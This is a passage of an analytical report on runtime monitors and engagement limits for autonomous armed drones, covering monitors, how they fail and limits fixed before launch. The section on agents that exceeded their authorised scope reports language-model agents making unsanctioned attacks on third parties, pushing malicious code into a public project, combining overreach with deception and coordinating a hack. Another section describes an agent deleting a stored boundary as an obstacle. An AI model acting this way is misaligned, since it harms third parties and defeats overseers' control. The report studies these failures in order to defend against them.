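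1. The agent proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller, which may itself be an unverified neural network, builds a plan that begins with that command and is supposed to end safely.
3. The decision module simulates the plan and checks that the system would remain safe throughout, and indefinitely afterwards.
4. If the plan passes, the decision module stores it and carries out its first command, which is the one the agent wanted. If the plan fails or arrives late, the decision module carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

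For example, a drone might plan to fly 20 m further along a valley. The decision module would allow this only with a checked plan for getting out afterwards, such as turning left and landing in a field. If the next plan led into a hillside, the drone would discard it and follow the stored plan to the field.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, as long as it begins with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A decision module could achieve this trivially by rejecting every plan, so they also prove a second theorem, about transparency. If the agent's commands always leave a safe plan available, the fallback always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan, then the agent effectively has full control. Real components would fall short of these conditions. The safety theorem matters more here because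 it holds even when both controllers are bad.

They tested the design on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which researchers had mostly analysed with only two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet (53 m) under these networks alone, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much wider detours. With 15 aircraft, two collided under the networks alone, while the closest pair under Black-Box Simplex stayed 1,500.5 feet apart.

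Half a foot of spare distance is acceptable in a simulation where the decision module knows exactly where every aircraft is, but in real flight the position error would be larger than that. Mehmood and colleagues examined uncertainty in a simpler simulation with seven robots by calculating all the positions that noisy sensors or disturbances could lead to, which took a laptop only about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 simulation was slower. It ran at about 55 times real-time speed for each aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. Faster code or more processors could make the check quick enough, but either might be hard to fit on a small drone.

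The design also needs a plan that is safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, or that a swarm of fixed-wing aircraft could circle without crossing paths until a human intervened. After link loss, no human can intervene, and the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel, so circling indefinitely is safe only in a model that ignores fuel.

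### When the monitor is late

A monitor can fail by taking too long. De Niza and colleagues therefore add a timing enforcer, a small piece of verified code that runs just before each deadline. If no command has arrived by then, the enforcer issues a simple safe one, such as an order to hover.

The team tried this on a small Parrot drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person steered with an Xbox game controller, standing in for a machine-learning system whose behaviour nobody could predict. The monitor checked each command with a general-purpose logic solver, and the team never managed to guarantee how long a check would take. When one took too long, the timing enforcer kept the drone inside the fence, so it was compensating for delays in the monitor rather than in the agent.

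The experiment relied on equipment outside the drone. The monitor ran on a laptop, and six cameras in the laboratory tracked the drone and sent its position over a network. A drone cut off from its operators would need to carry the computer and a way to determine its position.

### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, applied runtime assurance to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the same distance by more traditional means:

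- one uses satellite navigation (GPS), and the system normally prefers it;
- one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate;
- one adds up measured accelerations, and serves when neither of the others is available.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager predicts where the aircraft would stop, then orders it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Collins generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that they were correct. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps the aircraft resume after an unnecessary stop.

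The slow command is a useful addition to the basic Simplex choice between two controllers. A slower aircraft needs less distance to stop, which gives the network more time to improve its estimate and the monitors more time to reduce their uncertainty. In the earlier example, slowing from 20 to 10 m/s would cut the stopping distance from 60 m to 17.5 m. An aircraft in flight can't slow down as much because it needs speed to stay in the air.

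The team trained the network badly to provoke errors. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, the size of the errors or the number of unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but not how reliably.

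Having three monitors helps mainly if they fail for different reasons. Jamming would first disable the preferred monitor, which uses GPS. The system would then depend on a camera, which could be dazzled by the same low sun that causes errors in the neural network, or on acceleration measurements, whose errors accumulate over time.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best-known monitor in military service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), watches a human pilot. It stops fighter pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too much on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

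Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a model of what the aircraft can do and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, at the last instant it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. During a training flight in Arizona, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and his F-16 dived. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began the recovery, and the pilot woke up in time to pull harder himself.

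Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. Castrejon gave the same totals in June 2023. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from this kind of crash. All these figures come from the organisations that built the system, and the 98% is a claim about what the system can do, not a count of crashes. But the saves are hard to dismiss, since an unconscious pilot in a dive has few other ways to survive.

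In one accident, the system was unavailable when the pilot needed it. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off into cloud in South Korea and partly lost electrical power after about 11 seconds. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the power loss made the aircraft's navigation data invalid. The aircraft indicated that Auto GCAS had failed, and a related recovery function that the pilot could have activated also stopped working. His main horizon display kept showing false information without warning, and he became disoriented. He ejected at 710 feet, and the aircraft, worth about $29 million, crashed in a field and was destroyed.

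The investigators blamed the power loss and the weather, not Auto GCAS, but the same electrical fault appears to have disabled both the instruments the pilot needed and the monitor meant to save him if he made a mistake. Unlike the horizon display, Auto GCAS did report its own failure. A pilot can act on such a warning, but on a drone without a link it has no effect unless the designers have made another onboard component respond to it.

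Pilots would also distrust a system that kept taking the controls during normal low flying. Acting only at the last instant helps prevent these nuisance activations, because an attentive pilot will usually have pulled up already. In June 2019, a test pilot flew an F-35C at low level through West Virginia to check that the software gave no false collision warnings at the low altitudes of real missions. Pilots can also override the system. When the FAA evaluated a version that NASA had designed for light aircraft, it measured both how well the system prevents ground collisions and its nuisance activations. It is easy to build a monitor that scores well on only one of these measures, since it can intervene all the time or never.

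A monitor that acts as late as possible has little room for error in its map or position. Auto GCAS relies on GPS, according to AFRL, so jamming could weaken it just when the aircraft has also lost its link.

The override would not transfer well to an AI agent either. Auto GCAS lets the pilot overrule it because a conscious pilot may have information the software lacks. In Simplex, the agent is the untrusted component, so letting it overrule the monitor would defeat the monitor's purpose. A remote operator could overrule the monitor while the link worked, but once the link was lost, the monitor's decision would have to stand, even if it was wrong.

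### Keeping the agent away from its monitor

The safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex holds for any output from the agent, but it assumes that the agent can affect the aircraft only through that output. If the agent can also crash the monitor, edit its settings or reach the motors by another route, the proof no longer applies. Enforcing that assumption is most of what makes an onboard monitor trustworthy.

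Separate hardware is the most direct way to prevent the agent from crashing the monitor. Mehmood and colleagues recommend it for untrusted controllers, which could otherwise bring down a shared operating system. A cheaper option is to run the monitor as a separate program on the same computer. MTSI's *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive*, a monitoring product that grew out of NASA research, takes this approach. Each component regularly signals that it is still running, and a hardware timer called a watchdog helps the system recover if a component stops. This guards against many software crashes, but a power cut would stop everything on that computer. The F-16 accident is a good argument for giving the monitor its own power supply and, ideally, its own source of navigation data.

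The agent should also have no write access to the monitor. It needs to send proposed commands, but it doesn't need to change the monitor's code, the coordinates of the permitted area or the clock. In a conventional autopilot, this restriction mainly guards against bugs. It matters more with an AI agent that can write code or change files while pursuing a goal, because if a boundary is stored in an editable file, the agent might remove it as an obstacle. If the agent can't alter the monitor, the monitor doesn't need to detect bad intentions.

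Small code is easier to check. De Niza and colleagues argue that enforcers can be simple enough for exhaustive verification, in which a program examines every possible case, even though the full system is far too large for this. Enforcing a geographical limit takes little more than comparing coordinates. Verification becomes harder when the monitor has to interpret a camera image, as one of the Collins monitors does. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are less complex to verify than the neural network. This seems possible for braking distances and terrain, but is much less clear for a monitor that has to judge the choice of target.

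Finally, the monitor needs direct control of the actuators, the parts that turn commands into physical action. If it can only send warnings, a faulty agent can ignore them. On a drone that is itself the munition, the monitor needs to control both the steering and the arming of the warhead, because disarming the warhead would not stop the drone from crashing into the wrong vehicle, and steering the drone away would still leave a live warhead in the air.

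All of this adds weight and cost, which matters on a $5,000 drone. A simple boundary monitor needs very little computing power, so most of the expense would come from separate sensors and a separate power supply. An army that could not afford those might still be able to afford a small, write-protected program between the agent and the motors. This would stop some failures, but not those caused by a false position or a dead battery.

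### Several monitors on one aircraft

An armed drone would probably need several monitors, and their instructions can conflict. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which describes a Simplex system for mobile robots, includes a simulation of two delivery robots with monitors for collisions, boundaries and battery charge. Each monitor has its own fallback. The collision monitor makes one robot wait for the other, the boundary monitor skips to the next destination, and the battery monitor sends the robot to its charger. If more than one raises an alarm, collisions take priority, then boundaries, then the battery.

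The programmers chose that order by hand. It is sensible for delivery robots, which can stop with an empty battery and wait for collection. The choice is harder for a drone whose shortest way home crosses a forbidden area, because staying out of that area might drain its battery and make it fall on whatever is below. Hobbs told Castrejon that combining different safety systems is one of the biggest challenges in the field. When there is no link through which an operator could settle such conflicts as they arise, designers must rank the dangers before launch, and they may not have thought of every combination.

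### Military work in 2025 and 2026

Most recent public information is about aircraft with pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16's system is being expanded and upgraded to better avoid sudden collisions with terrain. According to the newspaper Maariv, Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that will take control of its F-16s when they are at risk of crashing, even if the pilot is unconscious.

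By 2023, the US military had applied runtime assurance to experimental AI pilots. Two test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the X-62A VISTA and a Learjet, let new autonomous software fly within limits narrower than the aircraft's physical limits. If the software leaves this "sandbox", a human on board takes over. This suits testing because the person can handle situations that nobody anticipated. It is less reassuring for a drone on its own, where the fallback would also have to be software.

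The US-Japan SAMURAI project is aimed more directly at drones. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, the project is developing runtime assurance AI to let autonomous drones monitor their own performance and operate safely with next-generation fighters. The summary includes no design details or test results, so it is unclear whether the monitor would be a small, separate component, as in Simplex, or another AI system that would itself need checking.

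## Can an onboard monitor judge what the agent decides to attack?

The monitors on taxiing aircraft, simulated F-16s and laboratory drones all check quantities such as position, speed or distance from the ground. A monitor can likewise check the rule "Stay above 50 metres until the attack begins" with an altimeter. But no instrument on a drone can measure whether a person is a civilian. To enforce "Do not attack civilians", the monitor has to work that out from an image, usually with a neural network much like the one it is supposed to check.

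### Rules a monitor can measure and judgements it must infer

A measurable rule compares a sensor reading, such as altitude, position, time since launch or remaining battery charge, with a number fixed in advance. Readings can be wrong, and a spoofed position can be very wrong, but engineers know what a correct reading would be and usually know an instrument's typical error. If an altimeter is accurate to within 5 metres, a monitor can enforce a 50-metre floor by acting when the reading falls to 55 metres.

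Whether a lorry is military may depend on its markings, load or driver. Surrender depends on a soldier's intent. He may show it by raising his hands or dropping his rifle, but it may not be visible at all from above at dusk. Judgements like this have no equivalent of the extra 5 metres, because nobody can measure how close an image is to showing a surrender.

Engineers sometimes replace a judgement with a measurement that tends to correlate with it. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a NASA monitor for a camera-based taxiing system with two neural networks. The monitor checks the time of day, the blur in the image and dirt on the lens, rather than whether a network has interpreted the runway correctly. It uses these measurements because flight simulator runs had shown which network copes better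 with which conditions. One network was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. If neither is good enough, a conventional fallback takes over.

An armed drone's monitor could use the same approach. It might block an attack if the target covers too few pixels or the approval is more than ten minutes old. Such rules are easy to check and would prevent some bad attacks, but they only check that conditions are good enough to judge a target. They would still allow an attack on an ambulance if the picture was clear and the approval was recent.

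### Why the proofs do not carry over

The proofs behind Simplex and similar designs start from a safe set, which for a fence is a list of coordinates. To prove that a drone never attacks a civilian vehicle, engineers would need a variable for "civilian", and its value could only come from a recognition model. They could probably prove that the drone will not attack a civilian vehicle if the model identifies it correctly. The difficulty is ensuring that the model does, which the proof would only assume.

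*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains why computer vision is hard to monitor. Traditional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure a system's state and write down its hazards. In computer vision there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so the monitor has no simpler, independent way to check the network's answer. Rules about the network's internal activity don't help much either, because the activity of a single artificial neuron has no obvious meaning for safety. Researchers have therefore turned to monitors that learn statistical patterns from examples. Engineers can verify a monitor that applies fixed rules, but for a learned one they mostly have an error rate on a test set, which holds only to the extent that the battlefield resembles the test set.

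The braking calculation for a fence also relied on a known top speed. There is no comparable limit on how fast a recognition model's output can change, so its label for a parked vehicle can switch from "truck" to "bus" between two frames.

Even if the agent recognized its target correctly, the monitor could still miss that the attack was wrong. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that traditional hazard analysis has worked best for failures that engineers can trace to a broken component, whereas systems containing AI can create risk while every component behaves as intended. Suppose the agent correctly identifies a military truck, the tracker holds it and the monitor confirms that it is inside the permitted area. If the truck is evacuating wounded villagers, the attack is wrong even though every component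 worked.

The only remaining evidence is statistical. Researchers have proposed several checks that might catch a recognition error, though they can't prove anything, and the recent experiments give some idea of how often they work.

### A second recognition model

The most obvious check is to have a different model look at the same target and to block the attack if the two disagree. How much this helps depends on the second model's accuracy, which may not be very high when it views the target from the air.

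*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military imagery. European research institutes and defence companies had filmed tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people in France and Norway, in rain and snow and partly hidden by trees. They kept the 3,316 selected frames private, so none of the models could have trained on them.

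They scored the models by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The best score on the aerial images was 27.1%, which does not mean that the other 72.9% of detections were wrong. On small objects seen from the air, covering fewer than about 32 by 32 pixels, no model exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure. A target fills more pixels as a drone approaches it, so the monitor's judgement would tend to improve as the time left to act on it shrank.

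Scores depended heavily on the setting a model was trained for. The model that scored best on aerial images had received extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities. This training raised its aerial score from 17.5% to 27.1% but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9% to 18.9%.

These figures probably understate what an army could achieve. The models were off the shelf, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military imagery is still crucial. Some low scores also reflected harmless mistakes, such as drawing the box around a tank but leaving out the gun barrel. A separate limitation is that all the aerial footage came from one site.

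A more important limitation for oversight is that the team merged tanks and cars into a single class, "vehicle", because the civilian training data contained no tanks. They point out that a human operator would have to assess the threat. Even a perfect score would therefore have confirmed only that a vehicle was present, which the agent had presumably already detected.

The second model may also have learned from the same pictures as the first. Seven of the eight model families in the study were trained on Common Objects in Context (COCO), a large public collection of everyday photographs. If the agent and the monitor both started from COCO, they may be bad at recognising the same things, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

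### A test for unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks tend to do worse on out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those they were trained on. An onboard monitor could therefore check whether an image is out-of-distribution instead of judging the target itself.

Dario and colleagues tried this on runways seen from an approaching aircraft. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made an error on about 20% of them, counting a badly placed box as an error. They then added three monitors:

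- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle fit the approach for which they designed the detector.
- An unfamiliar-image monitor measures the brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in each image, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- An internal-activity monitor compares the values in the detector's last layer with those it produced when it was right during training.

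For every 1,000 images, the detector was wrong on 202 and right on 798. The monitors divided them as follows:

| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Good results rejected | Share of wrong results caught | Share of good results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar image | 41 | 150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activity | 40 | 66 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 48% | 39% |

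The unfamiliar-image monitor rejected good results almost as often as wrong ones. It caught 41 errors, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 39. Together, the three monitors rejected 408 images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors did. The internal-activity monitor was clearly better than chance, but it missed four out of five errors.

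The team chose simple monitors to illustrate a way of classifying them, so better designs may well exist. But they conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

The unfamiliar-image monitor worked as designed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images with moderate defocus blur. The detector was wrong on 42% of the images, and the monitor rejected every image, including the 58% that the detector got right. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the detector was wrong on 39%, and the monitor caught only about one in six of those errors. A drone that refused to attack whenever its camera was out of focus would be safer, but a simple limit on image sharpness would achieve the same thing.

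Unfamiliar content is harder to detect than unfamiliar appearance. A soldier who raises his hands barely changes the brightness, saturation or number of edges in an aerial photograph. Dario and colleagues note that detecting a change in content takes a method complex enough to interpret the image, which means another learned model with its own errors.

None of their damaged images was meant to deceive. Deception would probably make this test less useful, because the maker of a decoy tank tries to make it look as familiar as possible. Strange paint is easier to flag as unfamiliar, but the crews who painted stripes on their vehicles wanted to avoid an attack, so a monitor that blocked one would help them. That may be an acceptable result of caution, though an army would probably disagree.

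Some recognition models adjust themselves to the images they encounter, which could help a drone flying into fog. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, compared four methods for doing this on standard sets of corrupted photographs, none specifically aerial. The methods struggled to identify known kinds of object accurately while also spotting unknown kinds, and they used some of the unknown objects to update themselves. A drone using such a method could mistake a tractor for a tank and then learn from it as another example of a tank. After an hour without a link, its operators would not know exactly how the model choosing targets had changed.

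### Calibrated confidence

Recognition models usually attach a confidence score to each label, and a monitor could block attacks when the score is low. For this to work, the score should be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are correct. Dario and colleagues point out that neural networks are often much too confident when they are wrong. Their runway detector discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.695, a threshold they chose to balance false detections against missed runways. About 13% of the remaining detections were wrong.

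Better calibration would help, but a score that is calibrated in one place can be misleading in another, even if the model works equally well in both. Suppose that a model correctly recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 10% of civilian trucks for military ones. Near the front, half of the trucks are military. Out of 100 trucks:

- the model labels 45 of the 50 military trucks as military;
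- it also labels 5 of the 50 civilian trucks as military;
- 45 of its 50 "military" labels are right, or 90%.

Now the drone flies on to a town where only 10 trucks in 100 are military:

- the model labels 9 of the 10 military trucks as military;
- it also labels 9 of the 90 civilian trucks as military;
- 9 of its 18 "military" labels are right, or 50%.

The camera and the software are the same, but a label that used to be right nine times in ten is now right only about half the time. A monitor with a map could require a higher confidence score near towns, but to set that threshold it would need a current estimate of the traffic there, information that normally arrives over the communications link. The right threshold for attacking also depends on the consequences of aborting, which the score doesn't measure.

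### Consistency across sensors or over time

A monitor can also check whether the agent's conclusions are consistent. Dario and colleagues mention monitors that flag a label that flips, an object that suddenly disappears or a bounding box with an implausible size or position. Such a check might have caught the Lancet's swerve from an armoured vehicle to a pile of debris, because the object it was tracking changed abruptly.

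Such checks take time. In one of He and Schumann's rules, the monitor switches networks only after the image has stayed blurred for 10 seconds, which keeps it from switching back and forth. That delay is reasonable for an aircraft taxiing slowly, but a first-person-view drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres in that time, or 40% of its remaining flight if it lost its signal 500 metres from the target. A shorter check would react faster but raise more false alarms. He and Schumann demonstrate the switching in simulation and give no error rates for it, so their work offers little help in choosing the length.

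Checking whether a target's label stays the same over time catches only errors that change between frames. If a farmer's pickup looks like a military one from above, it will probably look like one in every frame, so a hundred matching labels from one camera are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent observations.

A second type of sensor is more promising, since it can fail for different reasons. A thermal camera might reveal that a tank is made of plywood, which would save a warhead. But a civilian lorry has a warm engine too, so the second sensor would have to detect something that differs between civilian and military lorries. It is not obvious what that distinguishing feature would be for a surrendering soldier or a truck full of wounded people.

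### When the monitor makes the same mistake

All of these checks depend on the agent and the monitor making different mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A monitor blocks 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

wrong attacks missed: 50 × 10% = 5

right attacks blocked: 950 × 10% = 95

The monitor allows 860 attacks, and 0.6% of those are wrong, compared with 5% without it. It blocks 140, about two thirds of them proper attacks. An army might accept that, depending on how it weighs a wasted sortie against a wrongful death.

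Now suppose half of the errors come from a sensor that the agent and the monitor share. If a smeared lens makes a bus look like an armoured carrier to the agent, it looks like one to the monitor too. The monitor misses all 25 of these errors and catches 90% of the other 25.

wrong attacks missed: 25 + (25 × 10%) = 27.5 on average

The monitor blocks as many proper attacks as before but now misses more than half of the wrong ones, and 3.1% of the attacks that go ahead are wrong. Its test results might still look excellent if engineers tested it only on errors it can detect.

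In general, if there are E errors, a share s of them is invisible to the monitor, and the monitor catches a share c of the rest:

errors missed = E × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

With 50 errors, this gives:

| Share of errors the monitor cannot see | Missed if it catches 90% of the rest | Missed if it catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 16.3 | 12.9 |
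| 50% | 27.5 | 25.3 |

When half of the errors are shared, a far better monitor prevents only about two more wrong attacks. Reducing the shared portion from half to a tenth prevents 18 more, even with the original monitor. Money may therefore be better spent on a separate camera than on a better algorithm.

A second monitor that sees the same smeared image does not help much either. If it is as good as the first and otherwise independent, and either one can block an attack, the two together would miss about 25 errors when there is a shared cause and 0.5 when there isn't. Either way, they would block around 180 proper attacks instead of 95.

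The assumed rates, 90% of errors caught and 10% of good results rejected, are also generous. In the runway experiment, all three monitors together caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the good results. The experiment also shows a shared failure, since the internal-activity monitor depends on the network it checks and got worse when the detector did. It caught about 20% of the errors on the undamaged images, but only about 6% under the heaviest random noise, when the detector was wrong on 82% of images.

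A more sophisticated monitor can have the same weakness if it relies on the agent's own perception software. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a runtime monitor for an air-taxi drone. The monitor looks for places along the route where the drone might get into trouble, using a list of objects that the drone's perception software has detected. The list lets the monitor reason about the scene in words, but if the perception software misses a person, the monitor cannot learn about that person from the list.

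### Language-model agents on platforms without a link

The drones in Ukraine mostly run agents that recognise an object and steer towards it. A language-model agent could in principle also read an order, plan a route, use the sensors as tools and decide which target to attack first. Militaries are already buying such agents, but for command posts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, so they have little to do when cut off from the network.

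None of the 2025 and 2026 sources cited here describes a language-model agent that plans and uses tools on board an armed platform without a communications link. The code recovered in Zaporizhzhia apparently related to recognising targets, which is a much narrower task. As with onboard monitors, the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such agent exists. It is even weaker evidence that none will be built, since small language models can already run on small computers.

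Memory gives a rough idea of what could fit. A model stores its knowledge in parameters, and the space they need is:

memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A language model with 7 billion parameters needs 3.5 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, and one with 70 billion needs 35. A board with 8 gigabytes could hold the smaller model if the agent and the navigation software left enough room. The model might also be too slow. If the board produced 10 word fragments per second, a 50-fragment assessment of a target would take 5 seconds, during which a drone at 20 metres per second would fly 100 metres. These round numbers are illustrative, and faster boards exist, but they cost more and use more power.

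A language model might therefore be useful as a monitor on the way to a target, for instance to compare the agent's plan with the written order, but too slow for the last few seconds. Image models are much smaller. Dario and colleagues chose a reduced version of a popular detector with real-time embedded systems in mind. But Liezenga and colleagues found that bigger detectors generally did better, so a tight limit on a drone's computing power tends to make its monitor less accurate.

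Language-model agents are also harder to vouch for than detectors. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on assumptions that hold less well for such agents. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, so small error rates add up. If every step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step plan is right throughout only 82% of the time. An agent that keeps a memory may also behave differently a week after passing a test, even though nobody changed its software. Richard and colleagues conclude that the existing record does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave in the field. They think narrower claims can be recovered if the methods mature, including claims about limited missions and about constraints that software enforces while the agent runs, which are largely the rules that a monitor can measure.

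### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

In 2026 several organisations reported that language-model agents had gone beyond what their users had authorised. One was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-security test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

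According to OpenAI, the task named the simulated networks the agents were to attack and listed several systems as out of scope, and the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had deliberately left that access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. It had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where the task could be solved as intended. AISI does not yet know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

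METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention; 25 involved both overreach and deception. It collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI investigating a July incident. According to their account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days.

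A list of incidents shows that something can happen, but not how often. Most agents in the AISI test stayed within bounds, and in an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

It is also unclear whether newer models behave better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But in September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both can be true, since an agent may behave better in everyday coding and worse in a cyber exercise. An army choosing an agent for a drone could not be sure that either result applied.

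### What tests on networks imply for a weapon

The ten runs out of 122, about 8%, came from tests of large models with open internet access and a difficult hacking task, so that rate is not an estimate of how often an armed drone would exceed its orders. A vision-guided drone cannot look for creative ways around an obstacle, and it typically fails by mistaking one object for another. A language-model agent on a drone without a link would have far fewer options than the models in the tests, because it could not contact anyone or download anything. It could use only the flight controls, the warhead and whatever files it could reach on board.

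Losing the link would also remove much of what limited the damage in the AISI test, because no one could review a drone's actions during a 96-minute flight. AISI credits human review and good security practice, and admits that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Its security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

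The finding that seems to transfer best is that telling an agent the limits of its authority does not keep it within them. If the permitted area is defined only in the agent's instructions, whether the agent stays within it depends on how it interprets them. A separate monitor that checks coordinates against the permitted area and controls the warhead does not depend on the agent's interpretation.

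The AISI report also says there is good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. An armed agent might respond to such a task by attacking the wrong target. For example, a drone might be sent to destroy a convoy that has left by the time the drone arrives. If its orders are to complete the mission, it could start looking for something similar nearby, and a monitor that recognises trucks might approve what it found. Designers can reduce this risk by accepting a return without an attack as a valid result, and by having the monitor enforce a boundary around the original target that the agent cannot change.

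## What can engagement limits fixed before launch guarantee?

People can limit before launch how much damage a wrong judgement could do, even though an onboard monitor can't reliably judge whether a target is the right one. Suppose a drone carries one warhead and can arm it only between 14:00 and 14:10 and inside a particular square kilometre. If those limits work, the worst possible result is one explosion in that square kilometre during those ten minutes, even if the agent mistakes a bus for a tank or pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

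Engagement limits fixed before launch guarantee that a mistake can only be so large, but they don't guarantee that no mistake will happen. If a school bus stops inside the permitted area at 14:05, during the permitted time, an attack on it would be within every limit.

### Five kinds of limit

People can limit attacks by area, time, target class or number. Designers can also add a physical interlock that keeps the warhead from arming until something has physically happened to the weapon. The table starts with the limits that depend least on what the weapon perceives.

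| Limit | What the system must sense | Who usually sets it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming interlock | Its own launch or motion | Designers and ground crew | It does nothing once the weapon has armed |
| Number of attacks | Its own releases | Designers and whoever loads the weapon | The counter resets, or many weapons each use their allowance |
| Time window | A clock | Operator or commander | The clock is wrong or the window too long |
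| Area | Its position | Operator or commander | The position drifts, or an enemy spoofs it |
| Target class | What an object is | Developers, then the commander who picks from their list | The software misidentifies the object, or its use has changed |

An interlock is hard for bad software to get around. American scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the ground, need two arming signals at launch. According to an Army manual quoted by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, one signal is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic. An agent can't make a shell spin by sending a command. But an interlock mainly protects people near the launch site. If a drone arms its warhead and then circles for an hour, the interlock offers no further protection unless another device can disarm the warhead.

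A drone that drops several bombs needs a counter to enforce an attack limit, while one that explodes on its target can attack only once. In either case the limit applies to each weapon separately, so 500 drones with one attack each can still make 500 wrong attacks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions restricts this multiplication within a single weapon. It bans weapons that release explosive submunitions unless they have fewer than ten and meet several other conditions, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

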